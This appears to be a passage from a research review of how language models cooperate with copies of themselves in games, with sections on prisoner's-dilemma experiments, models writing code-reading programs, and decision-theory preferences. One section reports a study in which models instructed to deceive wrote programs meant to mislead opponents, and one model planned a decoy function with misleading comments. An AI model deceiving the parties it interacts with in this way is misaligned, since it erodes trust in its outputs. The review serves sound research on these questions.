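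A statement about likeness, with no punishment behind it, did better than two mechanisms that rely on deterrence. But the average doesn't show how the gains were divided. One of the five models, GPT-5.4 mini, defected at every score in the main test. If it also did so here, 80% cooperation means that the other four models cooperated with everyone, including GPT. In the common table, each of them would average 2.4 against the five models, counting a copy of itself, while GPT would average 3.4. The similarity scores were high, but GPT's choice didn't depend on the other models' choices, and an enforced contract would have protected them.

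### Copies that need to act differently

A 2026 workshop paper by Za, Panos and Cuheln, cited by Kundu and colleagues, found that models cooperate when they expect to reason alike, whether or not they are the same model.

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told 13 models only that the other players were running the same model. The copies played each of various games once, without communicating. Two of the models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, were commercial systems, and the other 11 were smaller models that anyone can download.

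Sinishaw and colleagues scored each game from −1 to 1. A score of 1 means the best total payoff, −1 means the worst, and 0 means the total in the worst equilibrium where both players use the same strategy. With the commonly used payoffs, a score in the prisoner's dilemma would be the share of cooperative moves. Most of the smaller models scored between 0.2 and 0.65 in the prisoner's dilemma, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.47 and 0.60 in that game and two others. Gemini reached a perfect score in five of the seven types of two-player game.

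The smaller models generally did well when both players gained by choosing the same action. They did worst when the players had to choose different actions, and three of them scored below −0.5. In such a game with two actions, players who each toss a fair coin succeed half the time, which is the equilibrium result and scores 0. Two copies that settle on the same action always fail, a mistake that Hofstadter's Platonia dilemma illustrates. The models could have avoided it by randomising, because they answered with probabilities.

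It is hard to tell how much identifying the opponents as copies contributed to the scores, because Sinishaw and colleagues compare them with an equilibrium rather than with the same models' scores against unidentified opponents. Copies of a model may choose alike just because they have the same tendencies.

The smaller models also played in teams of two or three. With two actions to choose from, DeepSeek-R1 14B and Gemma 4 e4B still scored above the equilibrium in most types of game, but with three actions, nearly every score fell below it. In the two-player games, having more actions made little difference.

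### Models that write programs for each other

A language model can't check a claim that the other player is similar to it, but it can read and check the other player's code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well models do this with 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time. It still got 84% right when random strings replaced the names in the code, so it wasn't just recognising famous strategies by name. All the models were less accurate on programs that make random choices.

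Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each program could read the other's code while running. A match lasted ten rounds, and after each match each copy saw the other's code and the results and could rewrite its own program. Each pair played ten matches, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner repeated the process ten times.

They used the prisoner's dilemma with Hofstadter's payoffs and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gains 1 for collecting any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2.

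The models had one of three sets of instructions:

- **Selfish:** maximise your score.
- **Cooperative:** maximise your score as cooperatively as you can, without deceiving or harming the opponent, but defend yourself if necessary.
- **Deceptive:** maximise your score, and mislead the opponent where that helps.

GPT-4o classified the programs by comparing each one with the opponent's previous program. The cooperative models mostly wrote defences and rarely tried to exploit anyone. The deceptive models tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they regularly wrote programs meant to mislead, yet they didn't earn much more than their opponents. Every type generally scored best against the cooperative models, which lost something to the others, but not much.

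In one match of the Coin Game, a deceptive model noticed that its opponent always followed a simple rule for choosing coins. It planned a program that would predict the opponent's next move and choose the best reply, with a decoy function and misleading comments to make it look like a slightly better version of the opponent's program. The finished program makes the prediction but contains neither the decoy function nor the misleading comments.

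The programs read their opponents' code most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma they also became simpler, and many ended up as variants of tit for tat, which works by ordinary deterrence. Each match had ten rounds, so a program could respond to its opponent's earlier moves without reading its code. The experiment therefore shows that models can write programs that read each other's code, but it is weak evidence that reading code made the programs cooperate.

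Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also calculated which types would survive if those that earned more than average became more common. In the Coin Game, the selfish type took over from every starting mixture. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of only cooperative models and one of only deceptive models were both stable, so the result depended on the starting mixture. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner call these outcomes approximate program equilibria. Their test is much weaker than Tennenholtz's, because each population only had to withstand the other two types, not every possible program.

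Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also asked DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with similar programs, not only with exact copies as CliqueBot does. Two such programs, written separately, played 20 rounds in each of ten runs and cooperated in 85.5% of moves. After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. But the instructions suggested falling back on a strategy such as tit for tat when the comparison was inconclusive, which may account for much of the cooperation. They also suggested counting words like "COOPERATE" in the opponent's code, a method as easy to fool as the keyword checks in the LessWrong tournament.

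Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, independently developed a similar idea. Their method gives a language model the opponent's code and has it write the best program it can in response. The model then uses the program's scores and tests for errors to improve it, and the players take turns doing this. The method worked in several coordination games and in a cooperative task on a grid. These games are a poor test of whether the method would produce cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, because their players gain by working together.

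### Do more capable models favour evidential decision theory?

A model's views on decision theory should affect how it treats its copies. To measure these views, Oesterheld, Cooper and colleagues wrote a set of multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems. Some questions test whether a model can reason correctly about such problems, and others ask what it would do itself, such as whether it would cooperate with an exact copy in a prisoner's dilemma. They found that more capable models tend to favour evidential decision theory. According to Kundu and colleagues, Anthropic reported the same pattern in its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7.

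Some of the questions also measure other things. Emery Cooper, who helped write them, gives the example of an AI assistant that is checking a program for its user, Alice, and notices that the program will train an agent to act more as causal decision theory recommends. The question is whether the assistant must warn her. Opus 4.7 said no all four times, which counts as the causal answer, but a model could think that no warning is necessary without accepting causal decision theory.

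Evidential decision theory and functional decision theory both recommend cooperating with an exact copy, so a question about exact copies also can't distinguish them. Under functional decision theory, an agent chooses what its decision procedure should output, given that the same procedure may be running elsewhere.

The pattern is a tendency across many models, so it can't be used to predict what any particular model will do. It also doesn't show that greater ability causes the preference, and training can push a model the other way. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, a short research note, describes an experiment with Kimi K2.6, one of the models that cooperated fully at high similarity scores. After reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behavior that was rewarded, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to call causal decision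 theory correct.

A likely reason is that the training treated the two copies' choices as separate. If each copy's answer is drawn independently, a copy that happens to defect earns more on average than one that happens to cooperate, because both face the same mixture of opponents. Training then makes defection more common, even though both copies earn less as a result.
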